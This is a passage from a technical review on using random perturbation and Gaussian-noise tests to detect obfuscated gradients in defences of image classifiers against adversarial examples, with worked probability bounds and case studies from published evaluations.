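# Using random perturbation to detect obfuscated gradients in defences against adversarial examples

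## Background: how a defence can hide adversarial examples without removing them

Obfuscated gradients are a fault in some defences for machine-learning models. Such a defence spoils the gradient, the signal an attack uses to find inputs the model will get wrong. The attack then fails and the defence appears to work, even though all the inputs that cause errors remain. Testing with random noise takes less computation than most other ways of detecting the fault, because adding noise to an input doesn't require a gradient. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

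### Adversarial examples and the attacks that look for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that adversarial examples take little computation to make. They altered handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set, by at most 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. People could still read the digits easily, but a neural network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

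The limit on the change needs a measure of distance. Write $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the altered one. The two usual choices are

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2},$$

where $i$ runs over all the pixel values. The largest distance allowed is the perturbation budget, ε, and the set of all inputs within that distance of $x$ is the ε-ball. Under the ℓ∞ distance the "ball" is really a box: every pixel value may move by up to ε, whatever the others do. The ℓ2 distance limits the total instead, so an attacker can spend most of the budget on a few pixels. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.031. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such limits describe real attackers poorly. Their case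 for using them anyway is that they turn robustness into a well-defined quantity.

A classifier's true robustness is the share of test inputs for which it is right everywhere in the ε-ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so nobody can check every point in the ball. Researchers instead run an attack and measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. This is only an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack can lower it. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting input by input, so that an image counts as a success for the defence only if every attack failed on it.

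Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or works on a substitute model. Researchers usually evaluate defences against white-box attacks because security should not depend on keeping the method secret, a principle cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century.

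What the white-box attacker gains is the gradient. Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss, a number that is high when a model with parameters $\theta$ does badly on input $x$ with true label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

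$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, and the attack then moves every pixel the full distance ε in that direction. If the loss were linear in $x$, this would be the most damaging change in the ℓ∞ ball. For a real network, the attack relies on the slope at $x$ holding all the way to the edge of the ball.

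Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes a safer bet by taking many small steps and measuring the slope afresh each time. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the ε-ball, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. (For the ℓ2 distance, the gradient divided by its length replaces the sign.) The search usually starts from a random point in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack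 using only gradients would do much better. Their result is good evidence for the networks they examined, but it does not carry over to a network whose gradients a defence has spoiled.

### Two reasons for a failed attack

Suppose PGD leaves a defended classifier with 50% accuracy where an undefended one would have close to none. Either the adversarial examples are gone from half of the ε-balls, or they are there and PGD did not reach them. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, stated the two cases formally. With $x_A$ for the point that the attack returns, they are

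$$L(x_A)\approx \max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(x')\approx 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(x_A)\ll \max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(x').$$

The evaluator observes only $L(x_A)$, which can be equally low in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues were writing about adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. If FGSM generates those examples, the model can reach a low training loss in either way, because training never computes the maximum loss over the ball.

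Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define adversarial risk as the average worst-case loss, and a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true adversarial risk minus the risk measured with that attack. Obscurity cannot be negative, so measured adversarial risk can only err in the defence's favour, whereas ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the error on new data and can err in either direction. Neither the true risk nor the obscurity can be computed in practice, but a second, more successful attack puts a lower bound on both, and random perturbation can serve as that attack.

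Defences most often hide adversarial examples through gradient masking, which is any condition where a model's gradients don't help an attacker find them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) gives the nearest-neighbour classifier as a simple example. This classifier gives each image the label of the most similar stored image, so its output is constant across whole regions of the input space, where its gradient is zero.

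Their experiments with adversarial training contain both of the cases above. They trained digit classifiers on FGSM examples and then attacked each classifier in two ways, with FGSM directly and with examples made on a substitute model trained on the classifier's outputs. Against a classifier trained at a budget of 0.15, the direct attack succeeded on 10.12% of inputs at an attack budget of 0.3, and the substitute's examples succeeded on 38.54%. The substitute attack used less information but succeeded almost four times as often, which makes sense only if the classifier's own gradient was a poor guide. Against a classifier trained at 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31% at the same attack budget, and 29.56% and 10.30% when the attack budget rose to 0.4. The direct attack should do better when the gradient is a good guide, so the result at 0.4 fits a real gain in robustness, though FGSM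 is too weak an attack to confirm one.

### Obfuscated gradients and their three kinds

Gradient masking can arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that were so confident that they output exactly 1 and 0. Because floating-point arithmetic has limited precision, the computed gradients were then zero, and gradient attacks could not use them to find adversarial examples. Training can also produce masking, as in the case that Tramèr and colleagues analysed.

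In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from how the defence is designed. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, using purpose-built attacks that stayed within the original perturbation budgets. They sort the causes of obfuscated gradients into three kinds.

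Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence contains a step with no derivative. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000), so a small change to the pixel usually has no effect but occasionally flips a digit. Its designers' own attack left a classifier with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by keeping the encoding when running the model but replacing it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

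Stochastic gradients come from defences that use fresh randomness each time they run. One defence for ImageNet, a large set of photographs, randomly resized each image and then randomly padded it with zeros before classification, which made a gradient computed for one random draw unreliable for the next. The defence kept 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack its designers tried. An attack that averaged gradients over many draws, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), reduced its accuracy to 0%.

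Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence involves a very long computation, because the gradient is then a product of many factors and shrinks towards zero or grows without limit. PixelDefend uses a generative model to rebuild each image, pixel by pixel, into a more probable one before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The figure was that high partly because they thought it impractical to differentiate through the whole process. BPDA made that unnecessary and reduced accuracy to 9%.

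These defences are old, but gradient masking is still a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, lists it as an unsettled topic and finds no single procedure that works across fixed, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems. One of its cases is diffusion-based purification, which, like PixelDefend, cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. The software for several such defences computed incorrect gradients, so the attacks used to evaluate them followed the wrong directions.

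### What random noise can add

The simplest random test takes an input, adds a random vector from within the ε-ball, and checks whether the classifier still gives the right label. No defence can mask a gradient that the test never uses. Against a model with sound gradients, though, this is a feeble attack, and a linear model shows how feeble. Let the model's score be $w\cdot x$, with $n$ weights that all have the same size $m$. An FGSM step lines up every pixel with its weight and shifts the score by

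$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

If a coin flip decides instead whether each pixel goes up or down by ε, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}=\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}.$$

The gradient step is better by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Goodfellow and colleagues found the same cancellation when they tried noise as a training method. A network trained on digits with every pixel randomly changed by +ε or −ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained on unmodified digits, because random points in the ball were almost never the difficult ones. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

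Random noise is a weak attack, so it is informative when it succeeds where a stronger attack fails. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and more, so a gradient attack should do better than noise on average and on nearly every individual input. If a random point in the ε-ball causes an error where PGD found none, then an adversarial example exists and PGD missed it. Athalye and colleagues count this among their five warning signs of gradient masking, but it does not show why PGD failed. The gradients may be useless, or PGD may only have taken too few steps or had a bug, and the evaluator has to examine the inputs in question to find out which.

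Failing to find adversarial examples with random noise is much weaker evidence than finding them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random trial in a billion. A test with a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of detecting that failure. Adversarial examples can fill a tiny fraction of an ε-ball and still be easy to find for an attacker with a usable gradient.

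Noise can also be used to test whether a gradient is useful to an attacker. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress and rebuild an image, replaced the gradient of one compression model with random noise and repeated the attack. The result was comparable, which means the original gradient gave the attacker no useful information. The study attributed that defence's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

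*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, used random directions to argue the opposite, that its gradients were sound. For ten random directions $v$ per image, it compared the slope that the gradient predicts, $v\cdot\nabla_x L$, with the slope from two actual evaluations of the loss,

$$\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta},$$

for step sizes $\eta$ between 0.0001 and 0.01. The mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. This sounds small, but the median gradient had a length of 1.67, and in an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours the slope of such a gradient along a random direction is typically about 0.004. If the mismatch is an absolute difference, it is as large as the thing it is supposed to check. Even close agreement would show only that the gradient is correct very near $x$, which does not make it a good guide to the rest of the ball.

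Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, added noise to a single input and flagged that input as adversarial if the model's scores drifted towards another class. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, similarly told attacked images from clean ones by how far mild changes disturbed the prediction. Such a detector checks individual inputs while the model is in use, whereas the tests for obfuscated gradients assess the defence and the failed attack on it.

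## Sampling the ε-ball by brute force: the 2018 warning sign

The best-known version of the random test comes from a list of warning signs that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. Each of the five signs is a result that should not occur, or should hardly ever occur, when a gradient attack is working properly:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. Iterative attacks are strictly stronger, so one that does worse has probably got stuck at a poor local optimum.
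2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although it has less information.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could simply swap the image for a picture of something else.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate, although the larger ε-ball contains the smaller one.

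For the fourth sign, Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points from the ε-ball around an input on which the gradient attack failed. If the attack is sound, the model should classify all of them correctly.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" uses two of the other signs in its study of the ICLR defences. The strongest version of thermometer encoding included adversarial training, and its designers measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their white-box attack. Accuracy fell to 67% when they used adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model. The second sign is a transfer attack that works better than a white-box attack, as this one did. BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%, so the transferred examples had revealed the fault but caused only about a quarter of the drop in accuracy that BPDA did.

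The third sign appeared in two defences. The first detected adversarial examples using local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input lies among its neighbours. Its proposers' attempt to evade it had a 0% success rate, even with no limit on the perturbation. Their attack followed the gradient of the distance to the image's current nearest neighbours, which was a poor guide because those neighbours change as the attack alters the image. The second defence, Defense-GAN, rebuilds an image with a generative network before classifying it. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fooled its most vulnerable model on only 30% of digits and its strongest on under 5%.

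For the other four defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues based their argument on the defence's design or on gaps in its original evaluation. They report no random-sampling figure for any defence, so they support the fourth sign only by reasoning. They say that the original evaluation of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which they could not break, included all five tests.

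A year later Carlini and colleagues turned the warning sign into a procedure. The evaluator first samples far from the original image and, after each misclassification, searches only at smaller distances. They recommend a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images, though the figure in their summary checklist is only 10,000 or more per image. They also interpret finding an adversarial example this way more cautiously, as an indication that the other attacks "can be improved". They call the checklist as a whole "neither necessary nor sufficient", and a defence called Parametric Noise Injection passed a checklist of this kind even though its gradients were masked.

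### What 100,000 samples can rule out

Let $p$ be the share of the ε-ball, by volume, that the model misclassifies. If the evaluator draws $N$ independent points, the probability of at least one hit is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $N=100{,}000$ and $p=0.00001$ this is 63%. An evaluator who gets no hits can work backwards to the largest $p$ that would still give a clean result one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

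If 100,000 random samples include no adversarial example, the probability $p$ that a sample is adversarial is below about 0.00003, with 95% confidence. With the checklist's minimum of 10,000 samples, the bound is about 0.0003.

This bound holds for any network and any number of pixels, regardless of the gradients. But a small $p$ doesn't rule out an attack, since an attacker needs only one adversarial example. Testing more images doesn't solve this. If 100 images with 100,000 samples each yield no adversarial examples, the average $p$ is below about 0.0000003, but every ball may still contain one.

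The test can also raise a false alarm when the classifier is random. Suppose such a classifier gets an unaltered image wrong on one run in a thousand. It will make about 100 errors in 100,000 draws even if the added noise has no effect. The evaluator has to rerun the model on each misclassified sample to see whether the error persists. When Athalye and colleagues attacked two randomised defences, they also reported results under a similar strict rule, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

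### The geometry behind a clean result

A flat boundary gives a usable estimate of how small $p$ is likely to be when adversarial examples exist. If the boundary between the right class and a wrong one is flat near the image, at an ℓ2 distance $d$ less than ε, an attacker with a good gradient crosses it by moving straight towards it. A random perturbation of length ε crosses it only if its component in that direction is larger than $d$.

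A random direction favours none of the $n$ perpendicular axes, so the squared length $\varepsilon^2$ splits equally among them on average. The component towards the boundary therefore has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, and for large $n$ its distribution is close to normal. This gives

$$p\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt n}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. (Sampling from the whole ball instead of its surface changes almost nothing. In 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of its radius.)

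For $p$ to be one in 100,000, the boundary must be 4.26 standard deviations away. For a CIFAR-10 image $\sqrt n$ is about 55.4, so

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}=\frac{4.26}{55.4}\approx 0.077.$$

The boundary has to be within about 8% of the radius for the test to expect even one hit. Beyond that, the chance of a hit collapses very quickly:

| Distance to the boundary, as a share of ε | Share of random points that cross it | Expected hits in 100,000 |
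|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0028 | 280 |
| 7.7% | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.000000015 | 0.0015 |
| 20% | below 10⁻²⁸ | below 10⁻²³ |

PGD with a sound gradient would succeed in every row. Taking more samples hardly helps, since even a boundary at 10% of the radius would require about 200 million samples for a 95% chance of a hit. If a defence moved the boundary from 5% of the radius to 10%, the test would go from hundreds of hits to none, even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

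The test's reach also shrinks as images grow. With the same 100,000 samples, it is about 15% of the radius for a 784-pixel MNIST digit and about 1% for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, boundaries with all nine wrong classes at equal distance would raise $p$ at most ninefold, extending the reach only from 7.7% to 8.5%. Larger noise reaches farther, and at 13 times the radius it would sometimes cross a boundary at distance ε, but the model's errors on such noise lie outside the ε-ball.

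The ℓ∞ case is similar. Let the lead of the right class over its nearest rival be linear in the pixels, with weights $w$, and let $r$ be the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary. The lead must then equal $r\sum_i|w_i|$, the shift that an FGSM step of size $r$ causes in a linear model. If the evaluator draws each pixel's change uniformly between −ε and +ε, the lead shifts by a random amount with standard deviation $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2/3}$. Dividing one by the other gives

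$$p\approx\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt3\;\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\;\frac{\sum_i|w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\right).$$

When all the weights have the same size, the last fraction equals $\sqrt n$. One hit in 100,000 samples then requires a boundary within 4.4% of the budget, compared with 7.7% in the ℓ2 case. The evaluator can get back to 7.7% by sampling only corners of the box, where every pixel changes by exactly +ε or −ε, because this removes the factor $\sqrt3$.

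Sampling does better when the model depends on few pixels. If 100 equally weighted pixels determine the lead, the fraction is 1/10 instead of 1/55, and uniform noise reaches a boundary at about a quarter of the budget.

Real boundaries are not flat, so the estimate can be too high or too low. If the wrong-class region narrows to a spike near the image, $p$ is even smaller than estimated. Errors may instead fill much of the ball if the right class occupies only a small pocket around the image, and then a few dozen samples will include one. The test works best on defences with such pockets, especially if the model's output is flat inside the pocket, so that the gradient there gives no useful direction for an attack.

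### When the gradient is zero: the ballot classifiers

With sound gradients, PGD should easily find any flat boundary that random noise can reach, because it needs less than a tenth of its budget to do so. Errors that random sampling finds on inputs where PGD failed therefore suggest that PGD barely searched. The clearest case is a gradient of exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so each PGD step leaves the image unchanged. If the gradient is zero throughout the ball, PGD with ten random starts tests only ten random points. For $p=0.001$, those ten points have a 1% chance of including an error, while 100,000 random samples would include about a hundred errors.

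A gradient that is wrong but not zero can have much the same effect as a zero gradient. The attack moves the image in directions that have little to do with the loss, and may end at a point no better than a random one.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* explains arithmetically why its overconfident voting classifiers had zero gradients. The classifiers, which had no added defence, used greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles. One classifier was a ResNet-20, a common type of image network, trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles. Its gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 images.

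The cause was in the last layer, which turns two raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\tilde y_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}.$$

For one marked image the scores were 49.2 and −48.6, with exponentials of about $2.4\times10^{21}$ and $8.0\times10^{-22}$. 32-bit numbers have too few digits for adding the second exponential to change the first, so the first probability came out as exactly 1. The second probability should have been about $3\times10^{-43}$, which is below the normal range of 32-bit numbers, and it came out as 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, here $(1,0)-(1,0)=(0,0)$. The chain rule multiplies this by the derivatives of all earlier layers, so the gradient at the pixels was also zero. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

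The researchers ran no random-sampling test, but their results show three of the other warning signs. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It left the ResNet-20 above at 100% accuracy even with a budget of 255/255, which allows the attacker to turn any image into any other. At that budget, the one-step FGSM attack reduced accuracy to 0%, while three iterative attacks left it at 100%. The study does not explain how FGSM could do this if the first gradient was zero. A second ResNet-20, whose training data included faint and partial marks, became more accurate as the budget grew, from 16.8% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255.

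Random sampling would certainly have exposed the fault at ε = 255/255, where every ε-ball contains every possible image. A single image of random noise therefore belongs to all of them. Whether the classifier labels that image marked or empty, the label is wrong for 500 of the 1,000 test images, so random noise would have succeeded on half the test set, while APGD had failed on all of it.

Random sampling is much less certain to find an adversarial example at smaller budgets. The second ResNet-20 had an adversarial example within 4/255 of every test image. The flat-boundary estimate for 2,000 equally weighted pixels is that random corners at a budget of 16/255 reach only boundaries within about 1.5/255 of the image. Sampling would have found errors on images with a boundary that close, and probably none on the rest.

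The researchers repaired the attack by replacing its cross-entropy loss with the wrong class's raw score minus the right class's, $z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{right}}$. This is the numerator of the existing difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, whose denominator requires at least three classes. The new loss's derivatives with respect to the two scores are always +1 and −1, so the attack has a signal however confident the classifier is. Starting from a random point is less reliable, because the gradient can be zero there too.

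With the new loss, APGD reduced the second ResNet-20 to 0% accuracy at every budget from 4/255 upwards. The first fell to 50% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255. Its gradients had been useless to the original attack, but its 100% accuracy at 8/255 held up under this better one. A robustness figure is unreliable when gradients are masked, but it may still be correct.

### Two evaluations from 2026

Two papers from 2026 use the list in different ways. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) includes a random perturbation among its checks. Friedewald, Alla and colleagues studied a small classifier that runs on a simulated four-qubit quantum circuit and detects false data in power-grid measurements. They wanted to find out whether three added modules made it more robust, so they needed to know that their attacks were sound.

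They made four checks on one example for each of ten random seeds and five versions of the model:

- PGD with a very large budget must fool the model.
- SPSA, which estimates a gradient from random changes to the input, must not reach a higher loss than PGD.
- The reported loss must not fall as the budget grows.
- The loss that PGD reaches must exceed the loss at a random perturbation within the same limits.

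All 50 cases passed. The check on growing budgets was almost certain to pass, because the researchers carried the best attack from each budget to the next larger one. Without that step, the loss rose steadily in 35 of 40 distinct runs.

Comparing losses is more sensitive than counting errors, because a random perturbation can reach a higher loss than PGD without causing an error. Very few samples are needed to expose an attack that doesn't move the input at all. With a zero gradient, PGD that starts at the original input would return it unchanged, and a random perturbation raises the loss above that level about half of the time. One comparison would therefore miss the fault about half of the time, but ten independent comparisons would all miss it only about once in a thousand.

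Such a check cannot distinguish a good attack from a mediocre one, since PGD only has to do better than a single random point. Friedewald and colleagues themselves warn that passing the checks is not evidence of worst-case robustness.

They could have used random sampling for a much stronger test, because their attacker controls only ten numbers, two coefficients at each of five time steps. In ten dimensions, with a flat boundary and equal weights, 100,000 uniform samples reach a boundary at about 71% of the budget, compared with 4.4% for a CIFAR-10 image. They could also have tried all 1,024 corners of the box, one of which would be the worst perturbation if the loss were linear. The brute-force test suits a problem of this size far better than the image classifiers for which Athalye and colleagues proposed it.

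Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, did not include random sampling in their checks for obfuscated gradients. Their defence is a small module that rescales a network's internal signals, and they replaced a non-differentiable step in earlier scaling methods partly to avoid obfuscated gradients. Citing the 2018 guidelines, they found that PGD does better with more iterations and with a larger budget, and that white-box attacks beat a black-box one, as they should if gradients are not obfuscated.

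Their own accuracy figures still show that PGD missed many adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 57.01% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with the module and 47.51% without the module. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of three gradient attacks and one random search, the figures were 47.28% and 44.28%, so the module's advantage shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 3.

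Adding the brute-force test would probably not have revealed this gap. At ε = 8/255, random corners of the ε-ball cross a flat decision boundary only if it lies within about 0.6/255 of the image, and few images that close to a boundary are likely to survive 100 steps of PGD if the gradients work at all. Gonçalves and colleagues found that each of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks did better than its random search. A gradient attack could find most of the examples that PGD missed if it used the gradient differently.

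## Accuracy under Gaussian noise as a check on published defences

Sampling inside the ε-ball reaches only decision boundaries that are very close to the image. An evaluator can reach farther simply by adding Gaussian noise many times larger than ε and measuring the model's error rate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this test to check defences in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, and found that a group of failed ImageNet defences did not improve accuracy under noise.

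Errors this far outside the ε-ball are not adversarial examples, so they count against a defence only if they imply errors close to the clean image. For a linear model, the relationship between these distant and nearby errors is exact.

### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Suppose the model gets everything beyond a flat boundary wrong, and the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance $d$ from the clean image. As with sampling in the ball, a noisy copy crosses the boundary when the component of its noise towards the boundary exceeds $d$. That component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, so the error rate μ is

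$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

(For μ below one half, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative, so $d$ is positive.)

Ford and colleagues give the example of a model that gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt n$, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × 55.4 = 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) had already shown that for linear classifiers this gap grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

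Sampling inside the ε-ball would miss this boundary, because with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 it is 26 standard deviations away. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, it is only 2.3 standard deviations away, so the model misclassifies about ten of a thousand noisy copies.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, dispute that random noise can detect adversarial weakness efficiently. For a flat boundary at distance $d$, and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $R$, they prove that the share of noisy copies on the wrong side is at most

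$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{d^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. They also ran experiments on networks that tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. For each test image with a known adversarial example, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to a fixed multiple of its size. At twice the size, at least one perturbation caused an error on 0.17% of the images. At five times the size the share was 2.57%, and at ten times it was 40.57% (all medians over pairs of classes). For two standard ImageNet networks, noise at ten times the size caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images.

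This theorem is compatible with the formula of Ford and colleagues. The bound declines exponentially when $R$ stays a fixed multiple of $d$ as $n$ grows. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt n$, and if $R$ equals that length, the bound tends to $\frac12 e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, which does not depend on $n$. For a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is about one in ten million when the noise is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, and about 3% when it is 24 times as long, as in the example above. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, the noise would need to be about 167 times as long as that distance to give a 1% error rate. Sutton and colleagues are right about noise a few times larger than the attack, but they did not test noise as large as the formula requires.

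Their 40.57% is also far more than the roughly 0.003% of images that a flat boundary at the measured distance would allow. This is likely because their attack searched along a single gradient direction and so overestimated the distance. If the true boundary were half as far away, 2,000 noise samples at ten times the measured distance would almost always include an error.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

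The decision boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements. For each test image, they estimated the σ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to look for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. Results for the adversarially trained network deviated the most, with the nearest errors farther away than the formula predicts.

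Individual images can depart from the line by a good deal. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", for which the formula gives a distance of 0.246. PGD found a poodle error at 0.189, but when Ford and colleagues let it aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024. An estimate from the noise errors of one class can therefore be ten times too large. For a CIFAR-10 image the formula erred the other way, giving 0.081 where PGD found an error at 0.159. (The paper puts the noise error rate for that image at 0.21%, but at σ = 0.04 a distance of 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

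The distances in this comparison come from PGD, so they are reliable only for networks with sound gradients. If a defence masks its gradients, PGD will overestimate the distance, while the error rate in noise stays the same. An image far above the line is therefore a reason to suspect that PGD has overestimated the distance, though a curved boundary could also be the cause.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) objects that this account takes a network's performance in noise as given. That is a gap in a theory of why adversarial examples exist, but the check on defences relies only on the observed relationship between accuracy in noise and adversarial robustness.

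### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

A theorem gives a related result with no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let $E$ be the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong, and let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that fall in $E$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell, puts a lower limit on how many noisy copies lie near $E$:

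$$P\big(\text{distance to }E\le r\big)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Now let $r$ be the median distance $m$, so that the left side is one half. The expression inside Φ on the right can then be at most zero, which gives, for μ below one half,

$$m\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The two sides are equal when $E$ is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Among all sets that contain 1% of the noisy images, a half-space therefore has the fewest noisy images close to it, much as a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area.

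The right-hand side is the same as in the linear formula, but $m$ is the distance from a typical *noisy* image to the nearest error. The theorem doesn't limit the distance from the clean image. For example, a model could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond that. At σ = 0.1 it would get 1% of noisy copies wrong. The median noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image, so it is only about 0.17 from an error, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.23. But the clean image has no adversarial example closer than 5.71. Only the assumption that the boundary is roughly flat rules out such a model.

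The theorem also holds for defences with useless gradients, because it depends only on which inputs the model gets wrong. An evaluator could use it as a strict check on a gradient attack by starting the attack from noisy copies. If a deterministic model gets 1% of the copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the copies have an error within a distance of 0.23. An attack that finds an error within that distance for far fewer than half of the copies has certainly missed some.

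Ford and colleagues made the same comparison for five models, none of which were among the failed defences. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and recorded the median distance to an error. These distances were already close to the theoretical limit, so a defence could hardly have moved errors away from noisy images without also reducing the error rate in noise. For clean images, the claim that a robust model must do better in noise is still empirical.

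### The failed ImageNet defences

Ford and colleagues tested six kinds of defence for ImageNet, all of which change the image before an ordinary classifier sees it:

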